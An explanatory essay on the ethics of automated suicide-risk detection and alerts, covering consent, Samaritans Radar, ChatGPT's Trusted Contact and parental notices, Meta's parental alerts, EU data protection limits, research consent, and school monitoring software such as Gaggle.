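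The feature also does nothing for adults who have not set it up, and NPR reported in September 2026 that someone in crisis might find setting it up difficult. ChatGPT can still urge these users to call a helpline or emergency services, but they have to make the call themselves.

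## Can users consent to being monitored, contacted and studied?

Adults who set up Trusted Contact have at least chosen who will hear about a crisis. Most people whose words a platform scans did no more than accept the terms of service when they opened an account, sometimes years before the company built its detection software.

Medical ethics sets four conditions for valid consent. The person must have been told what will happen, why, and what could go wrong (information), and must have understood this (understanding). They must also be free to refuse without pressure or unreasonable consequences (voluntariness) and able to weigh the decision at the time (capacity).

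Automated outreach can involve four different permissions:

- permission to scan, so that software may search what the user writes for signs of risk
- permission to contact the user because of a flag
- permission to disclose the flag to someone else, such as a friend or the police
- permission to do research, either by studying the user's words or by testing a response on them

A user may consent to some forms of monitoring, contact and study but not others. Someone might welcome a helpline notice, for example, but never want a relative to hear about it.

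Terms of service bundle all four permissions into one click. Few people read them, so users usually don't understand what they are agreeing to, even though the information may be available. Refusing also means leaving the service, which is a serious loss for someone whose support group meets there.

An opt-out lets people refuse scanning and keep using the platform. But it treats silence as agreement, so it protects only those who know about the scanning. With an opt-in, scanning starts only after the user agrees. The company can explain this when it asks for consent, although people can tick a box without reading the explanation.

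The capacity to consent is harder to ensure, because someone in acute distress may be unable to weigh a long explanation. Platforms can avoid this problem by asking people, while they are well, for advance instructions on what should happen in a crisis, though those instructions may no longer fit when a crisis comes.

A platform that shows a helpline notice and keeps no record of it may need to do little more than tell users about the scanning that triggers it. The case for asking users first is much stronger when the platform would share information about them with others, because that cannot be undone.

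### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free app for Twitter (now X). Users who signed up allowed the app to search the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases that suggested someone was struggling to cope. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support, but did not notify the person who had written the tweet.

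At the launch, Samaritans argued that some people post about their feelings hoping someone will respond, that friends can easily miss a tweet, and that Radar would give them a second chance to see it. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, warned that failing to address such conversations could drive them underground. The charity also cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of worrying tweets and suicide rates, though this does not show that a particular tweet comes from a person in danger.

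Subscribers had consented to using Samaritans Radar, but the people they followed had not agreed to have their tweets scanned or their distress disclosed. Twitter users also have little control over who follows them. One critic, quoted in the information-law blog post *Samaritans Radar* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2014), asked what would happen if a follower was a stalker, who would now receive an alert about every tweet written in a crisis at three in the morning. According to *Samaritans Radar* (Basu and Jones, 2015), critics objected that the app was monitoring the personal data of nearly 2 million people, and a petition called for its withdrawal because bullies could use it.

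The charity replied that privacy was not an issue because the app read only public tweets, and that anyone who objected could make their account private. Bernal, in *Samaritans Radar*, answered that privacy comes in degrees. Friends in a pub can have a private conversation even though strangers could overhear it. Bernal cited a 2013 analysis in which 60 per cent of active Twitter accounts had fewer than 100 followers, so most users could reasonably expect a small audience. Users could also narrow that audience by starting a tweet with another user's name, so that it appeared only in the feeds of people who followed them both.

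An alert changes who sees a tweet, even if the tweet was already public. A follower who was asleep when it was posted, and would never have scrolled back to it, now receives it by email with a suggestion that the writer may be in trouble.

On 30 October, the day after the launch, Samaritans pointed critics to a list that users could join if they did not want the app to scan their tweets. As is usual with opt-outs, people had to know about Radar before they could object to it. Bernal added that people with bad experiences of mental health services might fear that joining the list would mark them as "of interest", and that someone could obtain the list and misuse it.

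Samaritans suspended the Radar app on 7 November, nine days after its launch, and apologised a week later. It closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. In its own account, the charity accepts that nobody had notified the people Radar monitored or asked for their consent, and mentions the concern that they would censor themselves.

### Who was responsible for the data?

British data protection law at the time placed most duties on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. On 4 November, three days before suspending the app, Samaritans denied being a controller, noted that the tweets were already public, and argued that even if it was a controller, exemptions would probably apply because "vital interests" were at stake.

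Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) disputed the charity's claim that it was not the data controller for Radar. Europe's highest court had recently ruled that Google was the controller of the data in its search results, although Google had not written the pages it indexed. Samaritans had launched Radar under its own name and for its own aims, and it ran a list of exempt users, which it could hardly have done without a role in the processing. If the charity was not the controller, the legal duties would presumably fall on Radar's subscribers. According to the blog's *The voluntary data controller* (2014), Samaritans later took on some of a controller's duties voluntarily while still denying that it was one.

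The vital-interests argument matters most for other platforms, since any company could claim that it scans posts to save lives. The law allowed data processing on this ground only if it was necessary and the controller could not get consent or could not reasonably be expected to. The regulator's guidance gave the example of a hospital treating someone after a serious road accident. Radar mostly dealt with people who were online and able to answer a question, and Samaritans could have built a version that asked for their consent.

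The Information Commissioner's Office sent Samaritans its conclusions in December 2014. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the letter. The regulator found that the charity was a data controller and that some of the flagged tweets very probably contained sensitive information about health. Samaritans had stored these tweets, along with a count of how often the app had flagged each account.

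In the letter, the regulator also rejected the idea that public information is free for any use. People take an email from Samaritans seriously, so a tweet takes on a different meaning when it arrives in one, especially if the writer was not distressed. Media reports suggested that only 4 per cent of the alerts were genuine. The regulator did not verify this figure but doubted that a system with such a low success rate could be fair. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, although it knew of no complaint from anyone who had suffered damage or distress.

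The regulator advised organisations not to collect people's information if they doubted that people would expect such a use of it and could not ask them. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out most automated outreach by third parties. A platform is in a better position because it can ask its own users.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact also alerts someone else that a user may be suicidal, but the user has to choose to set it up first. An adult enters one person's name and email address in ChatGPT's settings and ticks a consent box. That person then receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.

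If the software later detects a serious concern about suicide, OpenAI alerts the contact only after ChatGPT has warned the user and trained reviewers have confirmed the concern. In the sample alert in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It asks the contact to check in, warns that the system may have misread the situation, and explains that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

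| | Samaritans Radar | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | A follower | The user |
| Who receives the alert | Any follower who has subscribed | One adult who has accepted the role |
| What the user knows | Nothing | That an alert may follow |
| Who checks the flag | Nobody | Trained reviewers |
| What the alert contains | A link to the tweet | The general reason, with no transcript |
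| How the user can stop it | Join a list or make the account private | Remove the contact in settings |

Enrolling in this feature comes much closer to valid consent, but users consent only to disclosure, meaning that someone else may be told if a conversation is flagged. OpenAI's software looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in users' conversations whether or not they have enrolled, and ChatGPT shows helplines even to people who have never heard of the feature.

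The contact has to consent too, and the feature mostly meets this requirement. OpenAI necessarily receives the person's details before they have agreed. For users in countries where the law requires a stated basis for this, the company relies on its "legitimate interests" in protecting people, which does not require consent. A contact can decline the invitation with one click. Someone who wants to leave after accepting has to write to the support team, and removal can take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

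Users can withdraw more easily, but not discreetly, because a contact who is removed receives a notification, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. The notification keeps former contacts from thinking they are still on call, but it could also deter a user from removing a partner they have come to fear. To change a contact's phone number, the user has to remove the contact and invite them again, which leaves the user without that contact until the person accepts.

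### Do the people most at risk sign up?

OpenAI told NPR in September 2026 that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter, their editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account received no prompt about it, and when asked about it directly, ChatGPT first suggested that they might be thinking of another app. The feature was not yet available in voice conversations. In text conversations, OpenAI said, ChatGPT may suggest setting it up when a user seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts, which is when the explanation is hardest to take in. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would rather offer it to all users before any emergency.

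Even if it is well advertised, Trusted Contact may not reach the right people, because it asks them to involve someone else in advance. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, not wanting to burden or worry anyone was also the most common reason for confiding in a chatbot instead of a person.

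Other people at risk want such a feature. Ursula Whiteside, head of a suicide prevention charity, ran focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. They said it would help to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they had already found that talking to others helps, so they may be unusually willing.

In the worked example, the detector's results depend on whether users with signs of planning are more or less likely than others to add a contact. Suppose 10 per cent of the 998,500 users without such signs add one, but only 5 per cent of the 1,500 with them. The detector would correctly flag about 68 enrolled users, fewer than 1 in 20 of those at risk, and would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Before human review, about 6 per cent of the flags would be right, half the share in the original example.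 If 20 per cent of the users with signs of planning enrolled instead, the detector would find 270 of them, and 21 per cent of the flags would be right. OpenAI could estimate which case is closer to the truth by comparing how often its software flags enrolled and unenrolled users, although people who expect an alert may write less openly.

### Does a past choice bind someone in crisis?

A Ulysses contract is a decision meant to bind one's future self, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders to release him. Some psychiatric patients write similar instructions about the treatment they want if they become seriously ill.

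The argument for honouring such an instruction is that it expresses what the person wanted when they could think clearly, while a refusal during a crisis may be a symptom of the crisis. Bernal made the opposing case before Trusted Contact existed, preferring an opt-in to Radar's opt-out but warning that "People's minds change", as does their trust in others. Someone who agreed last year to have a sister alerted may since have fallen out with her. Bernal also thought that having to revoke the decision could burden a vulnerable person.

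A company can hardly tell from a conversation alone whether a user's change of mind is considered or a symptom. Trusted Contact doesn't require that judgment because the user can remove the contact at any time. This makes it a standing permission rather than a Ulysses contract, which would hold the user to an earlier decision. A user determined to keep a crisis secret can delete the contact during the crisis the feature was meant for. OpenAI's announcement and setup instructions do not make clear whether deleting the contact after the warning appears also stops the alert.

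A stricter version could delay any removal by a day or two if the user had chosen this at sign-up. The delay would protect the earlier decision from a sudden impulse, but an alert could still reach someone the user now had good reason to avoid. A simpler improvement would be to ask users once a year whether their choice still stands.

### Should detection itself be opt-in?

The main dispute about opt-in concerns Facebook's system, which scanned posts without asking users individually. Marks and James Toomey debated it in essays for Bill of Health, a blog at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center.

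Marks objects that a hospital that predicts suicide must follow rules on medical privacy and research, while a social network that does the same has almost no rules to follow. The network's methods are trade secrets, and nobody outside knows whether they are safe. Marks suggests regulating the software as a medical device, or treating platforms as fiduciaries, which owe their users care, loyalty and confidentiality, as doctors and lawyers do. The essay does not call for opt-in, a demand that Toomey attributes to Marks's other writing on the subject.

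In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, Toomey replies that Marks confuses treating a suicidal patient, which is medicine, with finding someone in imminent danger, which is closer to police work. Friends, neighbours and strangers already help with this when they call the police about someone. They make many mistakes, and nobody asks them to follow medical privacy law. Toomey argues that Facebook's software would be worthwhile even if it did only somewhat better than they do. Toomey once worked for a university police force, recalls that welfare checks took up much of its time, and knows of none that escalated dangerously.

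Toomey has two further objections to opt-in. The first is that people who decline monitoring are probably more likely to be suicidal than those who accept it, although Toomey concedes the evidence could go either way. The second is that declining cannot create a right to die without interference, because nobody has such a right. Toomey sets aside the debate about euthanasia and regards calling the police about someone who may harm themselves as a civic duty.

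The selection argument is plausible and fits what Lockman told NPR. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that people at higher risk were less keen on being handed over to a helpline or a human, which weakly supports the argument.

The comparison with a bystander is less convincing, because a friend who calls for help has usually noticed something about one person they know, whereas Facebook searched the posts of people nobody was worried about and could keep the results. A system that scans everyone's posts also raises far more false alarms than worried friends do, so matching a friend's accuracy on a single post is not enough.

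Toomey's argument about rights also assumes that people who opt out want to be free to die. Many may instead fear a false alarm, a police visit or the sale of their data. Someone can refuse to let a company search their messages and still hope that a friend who sees a goodbye post will call for help.

The two sides are further apart on police visits than on milder responses. A platform could scan public posts by default, tell users plainly that it does so, show helpline notices to those it flags, and ask users to opt in before it alerts their friends or family. Helpline notices, the least harmful response, would then keep the wide reach that Toomey values. This approach doesn't settle what the platform should do about a person who never opted in and appears to be in immediate danger.

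### Why Facebook's detection did not launch in the EU

Facebook introduced its detection system in most of the world in 2017 but not in the European Union. The Irish data protection regulator supervises the company for the whole EU. In 2013 it had asked what legal basis, if any, allowed Facebook to pass users' details to Samaritans when others reported them as suicidal, according to IAPP's *Commissioner to investigate suicide alert plan* (2013).

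The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives special protection to health data, including a company's conclusions about someone's mental state. A company may process such data only on certain grounds, including the person's explicit consent. It may also process the data to protect someone's vital interests, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. A lawyer quoted in VICE News' *Facebook legally can’t roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* thought Facebook would need every user's explicit consent.

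TheJournal.ie reported that Facebook approached the Irish regulator in early 2019 about expanding the tool. The regulator "strongly cautioned" the company against its first proposal because of concerns about safeguards. Tara Hopkins, a policy director at Facebook's subsidiary Instagram, replied that running the technology was "absolutely within the public interest" (GDPR.report, *European privacy laws to blame for continued self-harm content, says Instagram*, 2020).

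The compromise that followed was an odd result of the law. From November 2020, software in the EU could look for posts that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, make them harder to find and, when its confidence was very high, delete them. But it could not send them to human reviewers, who elsewhere might direct the writer to a local organisation or call the emergency services, according to Instagram's head, Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*. Reviewers in the EU could act only if another user had reported the post.

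Human review is usually a safeguard, and Marks notes that the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. But in the Irish Examiner article *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*, Hopkins explained that regulators might regard a reviewer's decision to send someone help as a "mental health assessment", which would make it health data. Deleting a post avoided that problem, although it could cut the writer off without offering support.

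Mosseri argued that the restriction had a drawback. In the United States, software found more than 80 per cent of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020. Friends might have reported some of those users later, and the figure does not measure how many of them benefited. Still, people in the EU whose friends noticed nothing could not be referred.

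In April 2022 Meta began sending posts from the UK to its reviewers, after talks with the UK's health department and data protection regulator. British users did not have to opt in individually. The UK had left the EU but kept almost the same data protection rules, so the GDPR's wording alone probably did not require individual consent. Regulators have some room to accept other safeguards. When Meta announced the change, it was still negotiating with the Irish regulator about the EU.

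### Studying people who were never asked

Consent is rarer still in the research that detection software depends on. Holmes, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention*, reviewed 43 studies, 31 of which used posts from social media, most often Reddit. Only one of those 31 sought the users' consent, and just 14 of the 43 studies discussed ethical questions in any depth.

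Many researchers think it is fair to use public posts without consent if the writers stay anonymous. Asking thousands of pseudonymous strangers may be impossible, and those who agreed might differ from those who did not. But this reasoning repeats Samaritans' argument that public data raises no privacy issue. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee. Holmes and colleagues point out that language models have identified individuals from collections of posts with the names removed. Asking for consent also has a scientific benefit, because researchers can give the users they recruit a clinical questionnaire.

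Testing a response on people raises a different problem. Simon and colleagues randomised patients in their outreach trial before asking for consent, and only those who received an invitation could refuse. They wanted to know what happens when a health system offers help to everyone at risk, and they could not have learned this from a trial of volunteers.

American rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The trial found more self-harm among patients offered the online course, even though an invitation to a voluntary course seems clearly to meet the minimal-risk condition. This result does not prove that the researchers were wrong to proceed, because a health system could have offered everyone the course without a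 trial, and nobody would have discovered the problem.

Koko's experiments had weaker safeguards. For its 2019 trial, Koko relied on terms of service that people had accepted when they joined an app for everyday stress, not when they were in crisis. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. Volunteers could edit or reject the drafts. Critics objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without proper consent. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that users had known about it. But a volunteer who chooses to use a machine's draft cannot consent for the person who receives it.

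Later that year the news site Motherboard reported on another Koko study. Software identified people on social media as at risk, and they received either the usual crisis resources or a short interactive exercise. They had accepted Koko's privacy policy and terms of service but had not signed a consent form for the study. The university researchers involved received only anonymised data, so they could treat the work as outside the rules on human subjects. Those rules are based on whether researchers can identify anyone in the data, so a study can fall outside them even if people in crisis did not agree to be part of a test.

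### What else happens to the data

A person who writes to a crisis service needs help at once and is in no position to negotiate how the conversation is later used. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had been giving anonymised data from its conversations to Loris, a company it had set up to sell customer-service software. Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement, saying that the data contained no identifying details and that texters had accepted its terms, which it linked to at the start of a conversation. After several days of criticism it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

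Anonymisation may well have protected the texters from exposure, but it did not give them a say in whether messages they sent in crisis should help a company train customer-service staff. A link to legal terms is a poor way to seek consent from someone in despair.

The law offered them little protection. Marks warns that a company outside the medical privacy rules could share its suicide predictions with advertisers, data brokers or insurers without telling anyone. A California law lets people ask what a business holds on them, including conclusions about their health, and have it deleted, but Marks notes that it exempts non-profit organisations such as Crisis Text Line. Stricter state laws could fail in court, because the US Supreme Court struck down limits on the sale of pharmacy records as a violation of free speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Marks therefore recommends a law that either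 bans sharing suicide predictions or permits it only for a narrow range of purposes such as research.

People may also misjudge who reads their conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but acknowledged that sensitive information can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. One person who works with the conversations told Cox that they did not think users knew humans were reading them.

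OpenAI promises users of Trusted Contact that a conversation "will not be sent for human review" without a warning to the user. In context, the promise covers review for a possible alert, but a user could easily take it to mean that no one will read the conversation for any purpose. OpenAI could prevent this misunderstanding by describing both kinds of review in the same place and letting people refuse review for other purposes without losing review for alerts.

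### Is it ethical not to study outreach?

Strict consent rules for research can have the perverse effect of making it harder to test a helpline message than to use it untested. A company that wants to compare two messages in a published trial may need an ethics board, a consent procedure and a safety plan. It usually needs none of these to show one of the messages to everyone it flags, although it knows no more about the effects. It is then still trying something out on people in distress, but without a comparison group it will not find out if the message harms them. Toomey and Marks, who disagree about much else, both want evidence on what happens after Facebook intervenes.

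Users will receive some response whether or not a platform runs a trial, and without one they often get the same response untested. Consent to research should be judged against that alternative rather than against being left alone. This is a good argument for trials comparing options that a company could defend offering to every user. It does not justify withholding help that already works, or testing an alert to someone's family without asking.

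Such a trial could still respect the people in it. The company could explain plainly that it compares different forms of support, let users leave its studies without leaving the service, and have an outside board decide in advance when the trial should stop. It could also publish the results, including bad ones.

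## Should parents and schools be told?

An adult who uses Trusted Contact chooses who will hear about a crisis. Teenagers share that choice with their parents, who can usually consent legally on a child's behalf. Parental consent protects children who are too young to judge a risk themselves. But a 16-year-old may understand a monitoring feature and still object to it, and that objection should carry some weight.

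A parent or school alerted about a child has far more power over that child than a friend alerted about an adult would have over the adult. A parent can take away a phone, forbid a friendship or drive the child to hospital, and the child can't easily leave. Schools can discipline students, and in some places they must report certain threats to the police. In an emergency, a parent is often close enough to use this power to help, but an alert to the wrong adult can do a great deal of damage.

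### Instagram and Meta AI

In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents if a teenager made a few searches related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. These were Meta's first alerts to parents about such searches, according to the BBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*. Instagram already blocked teenagers' searches for terms clearly associated with suicide and self-harm, and showed them helplines instead. Searches that count towards an alert include phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases that suggest the teenager wants to harm themselves, and the words "suicide" and "self-harm" on their own. Meta did not say how many searches trigger an alert, CBS News reported.

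When Meta alerts a parent to a teen's searches about suicide or self-harm, the parent receives an email, text or WhatsApp message as well as a notification in the app, with expert advice on how to start the conversation. Meta first offered the alerts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and had made them available worldwide by 13 August. By late October they also covered searches on Facebook, according to *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026).

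Instagram alerts parents only if the family is enrolled in its supervision programme. Meta told parents and teenagers in these families about the alerts before they began, so the teenagers had a chance to learn about them, though some may now search elsewhere. Other families may never enrol. Capital Brief reported that in July 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's parental controls were too difficult to use.

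Meta admits that it will sometimes alert parents who have no real cause for concern. For example, a teenager researching a school essay on suicide prevention could easily make several searches about suicide in ten minutes. Meta also recognises that too many needless alerts would make parents take them less seriously.

Since July 2026, Meta has also alerted supervising parents in the same four countries when a teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. It plans to offer these alerts worldwide by the end of the year. A person reviews every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert; Meta's announcement of the search alerts does not mention such a review. Parents cannot read the conversation, but ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) says they can see the general topics their teenager has discussed with Meta AI over the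 previous seven days. An alert and a list of topics could together reveal more than either would alone.

### Parental notices in ChatGPT

OpenAI has offered a similar service since September 2025. Either a parent or a teenager can ask to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other must accept. If the software then detects that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alarms will be false, but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent.

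According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the notice briefly describes the type of concern and includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI has since extended the notices to possible eating disorders and to accounts it closes over violence.

Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent when they do. A teenager who wants privacy from a suspicious parent may therefore find it safer to stay linked and stop confiding in the chatbot. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so they can't add an aunt or a teacher as a second contact. OpenAI doesn't mention warning the teenager before a notice goes out in either of its descriptions, although it does warn adults who have a Trusted Contact.

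When ChatGPT's parental controls launched, OpenAI expected notices to reach parents hours after the conversation that prompted them, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. Like the alerts to adults' trusted contacts, these notices could come too late to interrupt a suicide attempt.

### Do the alerts help parents or burden them?

Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely and lobbied for the Meta AI alerts, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be in danger. He thinks alerting parents without sharing the full conversation strikes the right balance. The argument has force because a helpline notice works only if the teenager acts on it, whereas a parent can stay with the child, arrange care and make the home safer.

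The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, opposed the search alerts. Molly Russell's family set up the charity after she died in 2017, aged 14, having seen large amounts of self-harm material online. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, warned that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good". In a statement carried by This is The Coast, he said the notifications would leave parents panicked and unprepared for a difficult conversation. He also accused Meta of shifting responsibility to parents while Instagram's algorithm still recommended harmful material to vulnerable young people.

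Meta's advice for parents partly addresses the worry that they will panic, but a frightened parent may not read it before confronting the child.

The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. Search alerts don't cover people who see self-harm posts because Instagram recommended them, not because they searched. Meta says it removes posts promoting suicide and hides more material from teenagers, but the charity doubts that such measures work. When it tested Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, 64 per cent were ineffective and only 17 per cent worked as Meta described, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Newsletter* (2025).

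Burrows called the announcement cynically timed. It came while Meta was defending itself in two trials over harm to children (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for terms*). But Meta's motives don't determine whether the alerts work. Even if Instagram recommended nothing harmful, some teenagers would still be suicidal, and some of their parents would not know.

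### What happened when schools monitored students

American schools have more experience of sending such flags to adults with power over a child. Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Bark scan what students write on school accounts and laptops, then alert staff. Many schools adopted these tools because they had too few psychologists and counsellors, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024). In a study of 14 companies, 86 per cent monitored students around the clock and 71 per cent used AI to flag them, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*.

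The school district in Neosho, Missouri, credits its software with saving lives. Tracy Clements, a counsellor there, doubted it would help until it flagged a student's search about suicide. Unable to reach the parents, Clements drove to the student's home and found what looked like preparations for an attempt (The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*).

The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes another case in Neosho. A 16-year-old texted a friend one night that she planned to kill herself. The software alerted the head counsellor, who alerted the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother before dawn. The girl had already begun the attempt, and they rushed her to hospital. The mother had not known that the district was monitoring her daughter's laptop, although parents in Neosho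 consent to the monitoring when they sign the form for the laptop.

The same article describes a false alarm in Connecticut. Three officers came to a family's door around midnight because software had flagged their 17-year-old daughter as being at urgent risk. The flagged words came from a poem she had written years before. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of her daughter's life.

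Neosho averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian's software in 2020, and then had none for four years. If the old rate had continued and the deaths were independent of one another, the chance of four years without one would have been about 1 in 3,000. Something probably changed, but the software may not have been the cause. Districts are likely to seek help after an unusually bad period, so part of the decline may be regression to the mean. Neosho had also taught students coping skills and where to find help, which Clements partly credits for the decline.

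GoGuardian (2025) also cites a study in which youth suicide rates were 26 per cent lower in counties that used the software, after adjustment for demographic and regional differences. Those counties may also have spent more on counselling.

Independent figures are scarce because the companies rarely publish their false alarm rates. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, describes records the Associated Press obtained from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 alerts about homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

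Officials still considered about 400 alerts, or one in three, worth attention, and they say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 12 per cent in the worked example, because Gaggle also looks for nudity and threats to others. The share of its alerts that found a suicidal student was probably well below a third. We also can't tell from the records how many at-risk students it missed.

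An alert that turns out to be a non-issue can still have some value if the response is gentle. In a district where about 10 per cent of students had triggered a Gaggle alert within a year, a counsellor welcomed the alerts as a way to meet students she might not otherwise have known. At the district's arts school, about one in four students had triggered an alert, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student there had to explain to the principal a short story with a mildly violent scene. The school's rate may be higher because its students write more fiction, which the software can wrongly flag.

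In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these students may have been in grave danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic. Emanuel and colleagues' study of involuntary admission covered only adults, so it does not show whether hospitalisation helped these children.

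The most extreme case in the investigation involved a supposed threat to others. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee were teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the chat, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

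Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the software, which should help adults step in before a problem reaches the police. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence. A company that sends alerts to schools can't assume that a counsellor will decide what happens next.

RAND, a research organisation, studied the use of these tools for suicide risk in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). Its researchers wrote in Time that nobody had documented how schools and police respond to alerts or what happens to the students, including whether they receive care. They concluded it was unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks. According to K-12 Dive, RAND recommended that districts tell families about the monitoring and any right to opt out, and that they track what happens to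 students after an alert.

### Exposure to family

An alert can reveal a secret unrelated to suicide. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, 29 per cent of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew (*Hidden Harms*, 2022). In CDT's 2024 survey, the figure was 18 per cent.

These figures do not measure how many students the software outed, because dozens of classmates may know the same outed student. The fall may partly reflect a change at Gaggle, which announced in early 2023 that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian". But a student who writes about suicide because of a conflict over their sexuality can still trigger an alert, and an adult who reads the message will learn about both.

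LGBTQ+ students were also more wary of involving their parents. In the 2022 survey, 47 per cent of them thought it appropriate to tell parents about a possible mental health crisis, compared with 63 per cent of other students. When CDT asked about sharing monitoring data with people at school or the police, both groups were most comfortable with school counsellors, though only 55 per cent of LGBTQ+ students accepted that.

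Stored alerts can also expose students by accident. According to Newsday, journalists who requested school monitoring records received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could have read without a password.

### When the distress comes from home

Imagine a 15-year-old girl who is gay and has not told her father, the parent linked to her chatbot account. He has said that he would throw out any child of his who was gay. One evening she tells the chatbot that she no longer wants to live, and explains why.

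A notice to him only needs to say that there is a serious concern about self-harm. But he will ask what is wrong, and he may demand her phone, which still holds the conversation, so the alert could lead to the discovery she feared most. If nobody tells him and she attempts suicide that night, though, the adult closest to her will have had no chance to stop her. He might also react far better than she expects, but a reviewer who reads only her side has no good way to know.

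School staff face this problem too. A technology director in another Missouri district considered paying for a version of Bark that would show alerts to parents, but hesitated because "sometimes parents are the biggest part of the issue".

Clinicians usually offer teenagers confidentiality with limits, which they explain before the teenager confides in them. They keep most of what they hear private, but involve someone else, often a parent, if they believe the patient is in serious danger. If there is time, the clinician tells the teenager first and discusses what to say and how. In this case, a therapist could tell the father that his daughter was suicidal and needed someone with her, without mentioning her sexuality.

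The law gives clinicians some room to leave parents out of a child's care. Since the Gillick ruling of 1985, children under 16 in England have been able to consent to treatment without a parent if they understand it well enough. American health privacy rules allow a clinician to stop recognizing a parent as the child's representative if the clinician reasonably believes the parent has abused or could endanger the child. Clinicians in the United States must also report suspected child abuse to the authorities.

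Platforms could adopt some of the same limits, but they cannot copy everything a therapist does. A therapist can ask about the father, judge the answers and see the girl again next week, while a reviewer sees a flagged conversation and decides whether to send a notice.

It is sensible to leave the transcript out of the notice, as OpenAI does, but this would help this girl only a little because her father can question her or look at her phone. The notice could at least advise him to ask whether she is safe before asking why she is upset, and not to search her messages.

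Changing when adults are told would probably help her more. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot with software that detects possible risks. When it detects one, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood them correctly. If the student confirms a serious problem, the system alerts school staff while the chatbot asks how severe the problem is, recommends a hotline and helps the student write a safety plan. If the student says no, a clinician checks the conversation within 24 hours.

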